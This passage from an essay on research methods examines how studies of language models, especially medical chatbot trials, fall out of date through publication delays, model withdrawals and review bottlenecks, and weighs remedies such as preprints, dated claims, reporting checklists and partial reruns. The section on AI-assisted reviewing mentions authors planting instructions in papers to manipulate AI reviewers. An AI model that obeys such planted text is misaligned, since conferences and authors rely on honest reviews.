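The finding that health advice is sensitive to wording has lasted better. In the Oxford trial, two users described a bleed around the brain in very similar words, but one was correctly told to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* describes an evaluation of ChatGPT Health, a later OpenAI product, by Ramaswamy and colleagues (2026). When the description mentioned that family or friends had played down the symptoms, the odds of a shift in the advice for borderline cases were about 12 times as high (interval roughly 4 to 37), and the shifts were mostly towards less urgent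 care. Adding the opinion of a relative or friend isn't quite the same as changing the wording, but both results show that details with little medical importance can affect the advice.

The same evaluation found that ChatGPT Health recommended too little urgency in 51.6% of emergencies, but this result may have depended partly on the form of the test. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) points out that the figure comes from 33 of 64 runs based on only four case descriptions, all of asthma attacks or a dangerous complication of diabetes. It reran the original cases on six newer models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, keeping the medical content the same but changing the wording of the questions and the required form of the answer. As its title states, both the format and the models' ability affected the measured failures. A better result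 on a retest may therefore not be due only to the newer model.

Keeping the old procedure can reduce this problem. *Comparison of ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek R1 in the Management of Ophthalmological Emergencies* repeated a test that the same team had first run on ChatGPT-3.5. Better prompting methods had appeared since, but the team kept its simple prompts, partly because most of the public doesn't know the advanced methods. But such a test may understate what the newer model can do for a skilled user.

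### When developers withdraw a model

The best way to check whether a finding still holds is to run the old and new models side by side, which is possible only while the old one is available. If a company has withdrawn the old model and a second team gets a different result with a newer one, neither team can tell how much of the difference comes from the model and how much from the procedure. The original result may still be correct, but nobody can repeat the experiment.

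Wolfrath and colleagues measured how often this affects biomedical research. In 41.6% of the 8,931 mentions of specific models in their sample, the model was withdrawn, or due to be withdrawn, before the paper's publication or within two years after it. Few of these models had been withdrawn by publication day, so most of the authors could still have repeated their work then. Among the models with a known withdrawal date, the average time from publication to withdrawal was about 18 months.

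The risk for commercial models is higher than the overall 41.6%. About 12% of the mentions were of open-weight models, which people can keep, and another 10% were of products with no published schedule. If all the counted withdrawals were of the remaining commercial models, they affected about 54% of mentions of those models.

For some models, the share of papers published after the model was withdrawn was much higher than average. Google had withdrawn Gemini 1.5 Pro before 43 of the 101 papers that used it came out, and OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-3 before 32 of 63 came out. OpenAI scheduled the original GPT-5 for withdrawal on 11 December 2026, the day of the first NeurIPS workshops. That is 16 months after its release, so every paper that tested it falls within the two-year limit.

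The overall share could also rise from 41.6% to about 56% if GPT-4o is withdrawn within two years of every paper that mentions it. GPT-4o accounts for 1,318 of the mentions, and OpenAI had announced no withdrawal date for it when Wolfrath and colleagues made their list. The list covers only models named in abstracts, and the team used GPT-4o to extract the names. Two people checked 50 papers and found the extraction about 96% accurate. Most of the errors were missed models.

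The Oxford trial, which critics called outdated, is easier to repeat than METR's first trial. Anthropic withdrew Claude 3.5 Sonnet in October 2025 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 19 February 2026, five days before METR published its follow-up, so nobody can now rerun METR's first trial with the models that most of its developers used. The Oxford trial used older models, but anyone with suitable hardware can still run Llama 3, and GPT-4o was still on sale when Wolfrath and colleagues checked.

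Even if a model is still available, it may differ from the one tested in a paper. Wolfrath and colleagues note that companies can update a model or redirect requests without telling users. Trišović cites a study by Lingjiao Chen and colleagues (2024), who found that the behaviour of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 changed within three months. Using dated versions reduces this problem, but only seven of the 40 studies in Iacono's audit identified their models that precisely.

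### How long scientists use a model

Scientists often stop using a model before its developer withdraws it. Trišović measured how long models stay in use by counting papers that used a model to produce a scientific result, excluding those that only mentioned it or used it to polish the writing. A model's lifespan is the time during which the number of such papers stays at or above half its peak. If use of a model peaks at 1,000 papers a year, its lifespan runs from when it first reaches 500 a year to when it falls back below 500. Each model is compared with its own peak, so the same standard applies to popular and little-used models.

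To estimate the lifespan, Trišović fitted a curve to each model's yearly use. It can be written as

u(τ) = P − c(τ − τ*)²,

where u is use at age τ, P is the peak, τ* is the age at the peak and c sets how sharply use rises and falls. Use equals half the peak when c(τ − τ*)² = P/2. This happens once on each side of the peak, and the lifespan is the distance between the two points:

L = √(2P/c).

Across 57 models, the lifespan fell by 23% with each later release year, so a model released four years after another would have about 35% of its lifespan. The curves that Trišović fitted to whole release years give a similar result. In those curves, c was 0.06 for models from 2019 and 0.45 for models from 2023. If both curves peak at 1, the formula gives lifespans of 5.8 and 2.1 years, a fall of about 22% per release year.

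Larger models, open models and models from companies all showed much the same decline, so the release year predicted a model's lifespan far better than its other characteristics did. The estimate hardly changed when Trišović set the threshold at a fraction of the peak other than half. Researchers therefore probably can't do much to avoid the problem by picking a particular kind of model, although an open one remains available after its use declines.

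The lifespan estimates are least certain for the newest models. The data end in 2025, so a 2023 model has at most three yearly counts. A curve of this shape can pass exactly through any three points, so an error in one count can change the estimated lifespan a lot. Some of the models left out because their use was still rising may also last longer.

The dates are those of the papers rather than the experiments, so if papers take a year to appear, a model's use seems to decline about a year after researchers stopped choosing it. A constant delay shifts the whole curve later without changing its width. If some papers take much longer than others, the decline is spread out and the model's lifespan looks longer than the period in which researchers ran it.

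## Ways to publish sooner and keep results current

Most of a tested model's age at publication builds up before the journal receives the paper, so publishing faster can solve only part of the problem. Researchers can also report and update their results in ways that keep them useful after newer models come out. Conferences and journals already use several of the faster routes, but hardly anyone has tested the proposals for keeping results current.

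### Preprints and arXiv's monthly limit

Readers can see a preprint without waiting for a journal or conference, but its evidence may already be old. In Iacono's audit, the newest models in three preprints from the same day in July 2026 were about 455 to 722 days old.

Preprints come out sooner, but nobody has refereed them. arXiv's volunteer moderators check that a submission is proper research in the right category, but they don't review it. Preprints also weaken anonymous reviewing. NeurIPS tells reviewers not to look for preprints of the papers they are judging, but a reviewer who sees one by accident is allowed to continue, despite knowing who wrote the paper. The conference may also treat aggressive advertising of a paper under review as a breach of its rules, so authors who want quick attention for a result have to be careful how they promote it.

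Since 1 October 2026, arXiv has limited each submitter to two new papers per calendar month and three in progress at once. *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026), which announced the limit, reports that arXiv received 40,363 submissions in September, leading to almost 9,000 support tickets. Monthly submissions had taken about eight years to double, from 9,869 in September 2016 to 20,569 in September 2024, and then roughly doubled again in two years. Boboris attributes the growth partly to AI tools and calls the limit a stopgap while arXiv improves its moderation.

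The limit applies only to the person who submits a paper, so the blogger telescoper (2026) expects large collaborations to get around it by having different co-authors submit. Suppose a laboratory has five papers ready on 6 May. If one person submits them all, two appear in May, two can follow on 1 June, and the fifth has to wait until 1 July, 56 days after it was ready. If three people share the submissions, no paper has to wait.

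People who work alone can't do this. Avasthi (2026) objects that a researcher with AI tools can now get from a question to a result in days, while the monthly submission limit makes the pace of science depend on how much time volunteer moderators have. Rejected submissions also count towards the limit, so a paper in the wrong form can use up half of its author's allowance for the month. Avasthi also notes that arXiv had already decided to require peer review of position papers and review articles before posting them. That could delay summaries of AI research, which already tend to cover old models.

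The preprint server's author cap hasn't reduced total submissions so far. Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026) reports a record 42,152 submissions in October. Submissions might have risen more without the cap, but most researchers can still post their work.

arXiv's monthly limit covers new submissions. For an existing paper, arXiv limits replacements to one a week, and only after the fifth version. A team can therefore add results from several newer models to a preprint without using up its monthly allowance. Iacono suggests that authors keep the results up to date in a preprint while journal reviewers examine the design, the ethics and the conclusions meant to last. Iacono did not check whether journals have enough specialist reviewers for this.

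### Rolling review

*Transactions on Machine Learning Research* (TMLR) accepts submissions all year, so researchers don't have to wait for a deadline. A team that finishes a paper on a random day would wait about two months on average for the next deadline among the three biggest conferences. Publishing in TMLR also avoids the wait between acceptance and the event, which is 73 days at NeurIPS. Rolling submission doesn't require less checking, because reviewers can take as long over a paper as they would for a conference.

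The time saved depends on how quickly the journal works. For a paper submitted on the NeurIPS deadline, a journal has to decide within 141 days to be faster than the conference. The articles in Gabashvili's mostly medical sample took a median of 137 days from receipt to publication, only four days less, though this includes production as well as review. Of the 545 articles with usable dates, 25 took at least a year. One slow reviewer can also hold up a paper for months at a journal without deadlines, while a conference has to decide before its event.

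Authors who publish in a journal can now also present their work at a conference. NeurIPS is hosting 88 journal papers in December, 64 of them from TMLR. This route is still small compared with the main track, which accepted 5,290 papers in 2025.

ACL Rolling Review, which serves conferences on language technology, separates reviewing from acceptance. Authors submit a paper to a shared pool of reviewers in one of several rounds a year, then send the paper and its reviews to a conference of their choice. If that conference rejects the paper, they can reuse the reviews at another instead of repeating the review stage, which took 64 days for ACL 2026. But those reviews describe the old version of the paper. Authors who retest everything on a newer model have more reason to ask for new reviews, so the system saves them less time.

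### AI-assisted review

AI systems can write reviews much faster than people. AAAI gave every main-track paper at its 2026 conference one clearly labelled AI review, and the system produced reviews for all 22,977 papers in full review in less than a day. These supplemented the human reviews, so they didn't shorten the schedule. For the next edition, AAAI still took 125 days to reach decisions.

Instant reviews alone would save little time. NeurIPS reviewers have four weeks to read papers and write reviews. Without those weeks, the cycle would still last 186 days, because the discussion, the area chairs' work and the wait for the conference take up most of it.

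NeurIPS (2026) is testing AI assistance for reviewers in a randomised experiment. For each paper, a participating reviewer either works without AI, can consult a language model with minimal guidance, or can consult one with more structured guidance on how to use it. Area chairs then assess the reviews without knowing which group they came from. This should show whether AI help makes reviews better or worse, which organisers need to know before they use it to save time. However, reviewers and authors must agree to take part, and volunteers may use the tool more carefully than other reviewers would.

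Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2026) surveyed and interviewed reviewers who had received AI feedback in a live review process, and found both opportunities and tensions. Interviews can show whether reviewers find a tool usable, but not whether it leads a conference to accept better papers.

AI review brings new risks. NeurIPS forbids reviewers to share submissions with language models it hasn't approved, which is one reason to build a special interface for the experiment. It also bans prompt injection, in which authors put instructions in a paper to manipulate an AI reviewer. If one system reviews every paper, a single weakness could affect thousands of them, whereas human reviewers tend to make different mistakes from one another. A language model may also have no information about releases after its training unless it can search for them, so it could easily miss that a paper's comparison is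 out of date.

ICML used AI at an earlier stage. *Retrospective on PAT x ICML 2026 AI Paper Assistant Program* (Jayaram, Cohen-Addad and colleagues, 2026) describes how authors could get feedback from a Google tool before the submission deadline. Reviewers and organisers couldn't see the feedback. The tool doesn't shorten the review, but a paper that avoids a rejection because of the feedback gets to a conference at least three months sooner. The organisers surveyed authors afterwards, which is a good way to find out whether they liked the feedback but not whether it prevented rejections.

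### Rules on very recent work

NeurIPS's rule against rejecting a submission over competing papers from after 1 March removes one reason for rejection, which delays publication by months, but doesn't change the conference calendar. Authors also don't have to start new experiments every time a competing preprint appears in the last weeks before the deadline.

The drawback is that reviewers may accept a method even though a better one appeared before the deadline. The conference opens 280 days after the 1 March cut-off. At METR's latest doubling time, the length of software tasks that AI can complete grows nearly sixfold over that period.

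NeurIPS limits this drawback by counting any paper that influenced a submission as earlier work, however recent, and by giving extra scrutiny to submissions that closely resemble recent work. It also treats preprints and published papers alike, so a competitor's work counts from the day it goes online.

The rule doesn't cover new models, so a reviewer can still ask why a team didn't test a model that came out in April. A similar cut-off for models would protect careful studies from repeated requests for new tests. Requiring authors to state the cut-off date in the paper would also make this fairer to readers.

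### The case for slow outside review

The legal scholar Julia Powles argues that without slow outside research, companies would be left to check themselves. Developers often publish the first scores for a new model, and they choose the tests, the settings and the older models to compare it with. If researchers stopped doing studies that take longer than a product cycle, the public would have to rely much more on those scores.

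Some problems also take a long time to find. In the Oxford health trial, the chatbots' main weakness became clear only when real people used them, and a quick benchmark would have missed it.

These are good reasons for independent research, but they don't justify every month of delay. A university team is just as independent when it posts a preprint as when it presents the paper at a conference seven months later. Anyone defending the wait has to show that reviewers use it to catch mistakes.

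Heavy submission loads make that harder. In 2026, ICLR's submissions grew so much faster than its pool of reviewers that the average reviewer has over 40% more work, assuming each paper still gets the same number of reviews. When authors are late with reviews they owe, NeurIPS now hides the reviews of their own papers until they finish or the response period is nearly over. As a last resort, it can reject the papers of grossly negligent reviewers. Organisers evidently worry about careless reviewing, though we can't tell from these rules how common it is.

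Papers would be better published sooner by cutting the time after the decision, when nobody is checking them. Cutting reviewers' reading time is a bad way to speed up publication because reviewers are already under so much pressure.

Authors can also correct a preprint without going through a conference, as Gringras and Salahshoor did when they withdrew their estimate of the effect of peer review. But people who read only the first version may still be repeating the estimate. That risk is the main argument for reviewing papers before publication.

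### From "AI cannot" to a dated claim

Iacono's template for a claim that includes a date is "snapshot X, run on date Y, achieved Z under configuration C", where a snapshot is a fixed version of a model.

The hypothetical medical study that Gringras and Salahshoor describe, in which researchers test only GPT-4o mini, shows how this works. Its abstract concludes:

> Large language models fail at clinical diagnosis.

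With invented results, a dated version could read:

> Between 2 and 6 March 2026, we tested GPT-4o mini, a small and cheap language model, on 200 written cases. We used the 18 July 2024 version through OpenAI's API, with one attempt per case and no worked examples, tools or web search. The model has no reasoning mode. It named the correct diagnosis in 104 cases (52%, 95% interval 45% to 59%). Three doctors who read the same cases averaged 74%. These results do not show how well stronger models would do.

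The second version is much longer and less exciting, but it will still be true in ten years. A journalist could turn it into "AI fails at diagnosis" only by leaving out the model's name and the last sentence. If the authors think part of the finding will last, such as a particular kind of mistake, they can add it as a separate claim and explain why they expect newer models to make that mistake too.

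Authors can make this change even after acceptance, when NeurIPS lets them edit the title and abstract as long as the new version doesn't differ substantially from the original. NeurIPS (2026) also asks for a plain-language summary of up to 150 words for readers such as journalists and policymakers. The summary should also name the model and the date, since many of its readers won't open the paper.

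Medical researchers are getting better at specifying which model they used. Bin Tareaf and colleagues found that among records naming a model family, the share that also gave a version, an access date or a similar detail rose from 38% in 2023 to 74% in 2026.

### Checklists for authors

Gringras and Salahshoor propose a 13-item checklist called VERSIO-AI for papers that test language models. It covers four subjects.

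| Subject | What authors should report |
|---|---|
| Model | Exact version; provider and means of access; dates of the tests |
| Choice of model | Its tier within the family and the reason for choosing it; whether the claim is about the best models, models in ordinary use or one tier; what the model is compared with |
| Settings | Reasoning mode; amount of reasoning; tools and search; surrounding software; prompts |
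| Results | Sampling settings and number of runs; whether the conclusion fits the evidence |

Gringras and Salahshoor want journals to reject papers without review if they omit the exact model version, the kind of claim or, where the model has one, the reasoning mode. Reporting these three items takes about two sentences. But the separate document that details the checklist instead requires the version and the test date. Gringras and Salahshoor acknowledge that they still have to reconcile the two rules.

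The minimum should include the test date, because most papers leave it out and the audit's main result depended on guessing it. A journal could require all four items.

Very few papers would pass the full checklist today. Gringras and Salahshoor checked 3,052 full papers for a shorter list of settings, and only 1.2% reported every setting that applied to their model. The share rose from 0.6% for papers from 2023 to 3% for those from 2026.

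Another checklist may not change much unless editors enforce it. Under the CONSORT-AI guideline, trial reports should already give the version of the algorithm, but only half of the randomised trials that named a model gave a version or similar detail in the title or abstract, though some of the others may give it in the full text. Bin Tareaf and colleagues think that enforcement at submission would solve the problem. An editor can quickly check whether a version number is there, but nobody has shown that such checks lead researchers to test newer models or draw narrower conclusions.

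Gringras and Salahshoor don't estimate what their checklist would achieve. They plan to repeat the audit in 2028, and they warn that a smaller gap by then wouldn't prove the checklist caused it. Their free tool, FrontierLag, lets readers enter a paper's identifier and see how far its model trailed the frontier. This helps with papers already published, whose authors are unlikely to go back and fill in a checklist.

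Iacono's six reporting practices go further, because they also cover what authors do after the tests:

1. Say what kind of claim the paper makes and how current it needs to be.
2. Report the exact model, dates, settings and, where relevant, cost.
3. At acceptance, add a note on new models and other changes since the tests, and say which conclusions they might affect.
4. For important claims that are likely to change, plan a small rerun on a newer model in advance.
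5. Keep the original analysis and publish any update as a dated addition.
6. Decide what will trigger the next update, and word the results as dated observations.

Adding a note at acceptance takes the least work of these options because it needs no new experiment. Iacono's own paper has such a note, written ten days after data collection ended. In it, Iacono listed two new Google models and explained that they didn't affect the findings, because those came from counting features of published papers.

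Iacono couldn't follow every practice, however. Iacono used an OpenAI model through ChatGPT to help produce the paper, but ChatGPT didn't show the exact version, and Iacono hadn't recorded the session times or the cost. Researchers who want an exact version usually have to use a programming interface or an open-weight model, and they have to start keeping records before the work begins.

### Rerunning part of a study

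Suppose a journal accepts the GPT-4o mini study in September, and the authors want to know how a newer model would do. They could rerun 40 of the 104 cases that the old model got right and 40 of the 96 that it got wrong, chosen at random within each group. If the newer model solves 38 of the first 40 and 30 of the second, its estimated score on all the cases is

0.52 × 38/40 + 0.48 × 30/40 ≈ 85%,

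with a 95% interval of roughly 78% to 93%. That is precise enough to show that a conclusion based on the old score of 52% doesn't hold for the newer model, although the authors reran only 40% of the cases.

Iacono recommends concentrating on difficult, borderline and safety-critical cases. These are the right cases for checking whether a particular failure persists, but they can't give an overall score. If the authors reran only the failures, they would also miss any new mistakes on cases the old model had solved. They should rerun GPT-4o mini alongside the new model, because a model's answers vary between attempts and GPT-4o mini itself might now solve some of its old failures. Nobody has yet tested how well such small reruns predict the results of full ones.

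Iacono calls full reruns costly but gives no figure. The cost depends mostly on how much human work the study needs. Running all 200 cases would have cost $60 in January 2025 and eight cents by mid-2026, if each case cost as much as one question on a PhD-level science test for a model that scores well on it. Long medical cases or long reasoning would cost more, but still little compared with the researchers' salaries. If a doctor needs ten minutes to judge each answer, judging 200 answers takes 33 hours, and judging the smaller rerun takes 13.

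A rerun at acceptance is realistic for most benchmark papers but not for most trials with human subjects, because rerunning a trial means doing a new study. METR paid the developers in its first trial $150 an hour, so the 143 hours of screen recordings that Becker and colleagues labelled represent more than $21,000 in pay, not counting the researchers' own work.

Gringras and Salahshoor want funders to pay for access to the best models. Otherwise, they argue, only rich groups with close ties to industry may be able to test them properly. Cheaper access would help new studies of the best models more than it would help small reruns, because the model's price is rarely the main obstacle to a small rerun.

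A newer model may also have been trained on the test. Gringras and Salahshoor cite Balloccu and colleagues, who reviewed 255 studies and found that researchers had exposed about 4.7 million benchmark samples to ChatGPT's models within a year. If the authors post their 200 cases in May, a model released in September may have been trained on them, and part of its improvement may come from memorization. Keeping some cases private for the rerun would reduce this risk.

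### Keeping an open model for comparison

A team that tests an open-weight model along with the best closed one can archive the open model, with its software and settings, for later comparisons. This helps even if the open model is weaker. Suppose the open model scores 50% in the original study and 55% when another team repeats the test two years later. By then the original closed model is no longer available, and the newest one scores 80%. The change in the archived model's score suggests that about five points of any difference between the two closed models' scores come from the new team's procedure.

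This correction is only rough, because a change in wording may help one model more than another. It also requires suitable hardware and someone to maintain the files.

### Trials in which the model can change

Bin Tareaf and colleagues suggest two ways to stop trials from testing old models. Researchers could name the newest model when they register the trial and adapt later, or design the trial so that the model can be replaced. The first option helps little if they don't adapt, because a model that was new at registration may be well over a year old when the results appear.

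In a trial with a replaceable model, researchers might randomly assign doctors to work with or without an AI assistant and upgrade the assistant on dates set in advance. Random assignment would have to continue after each upgrade, so that every version has its own comparison group from the same months. Otherwise, an improvement after an upgrade could come from doctors getting used to the assistant or from an easier mix of patients.

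The main drawback is that the estimate for each model is less precise. If a trial has 1,200 participants and uses three models for equal periods, each model gets 400 participants. The margin of error for each model is then √3, or about 1.7, times as wide as in a trial that uses one model throughout. The researchers can still combine all 1,200 participants to estimate the average effect of having an assistant, and that average may be more useful to a hospital that will keep upgrading.

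Medical researchers already run platform trials, which add and drop treatments as they go. Bin Tareaf and colleagues don't report a platform trial of a language model. METR's second trial of developers came fairly close, because the developers had moved to newer tools since the first. But changes in pay, recruitment and the developers' willingness to work without AI made the two trials hard to compare.

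A safety problem could also force researchers to choose between following the trial plan and protecting patients. If a new version gives dangerous advice, they need to be able to go back to the old one, which the developer may have withdrawn by then. They would be wise to agree with the developer on access to the old version before the trial starts.

### Reporting a trend

A paper can also report how scores change from one model to the next. Suppose the best models of 2024, 2025 and 2026 score 30%, 45% and 62% on a set of legal questions. The odds of a correct answer have roughly doubled each year, and if that continues, the best model of 2027 will score about 76%. The 62% score will look old once the next model comes out, but readers can still compare the new model with the trend. A score of 76% would confirm it, while 90% would mean that progress had sped up and 63% that it had slowed down.

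To do this, researchers need access to older models, or at least their results on the same test under the same conditions. They also need a test hard enough to leave room for improvement. With only three models, one unusually good or bad release can change the trend a lot.

METR has followed this approach since 2025 by adding models to the same chart. Its first estimate of the doubling time stayed current for longer than the individual model scores it was based on, but the trend has also needed correcting, and the chart takes a lot of work to maintain.
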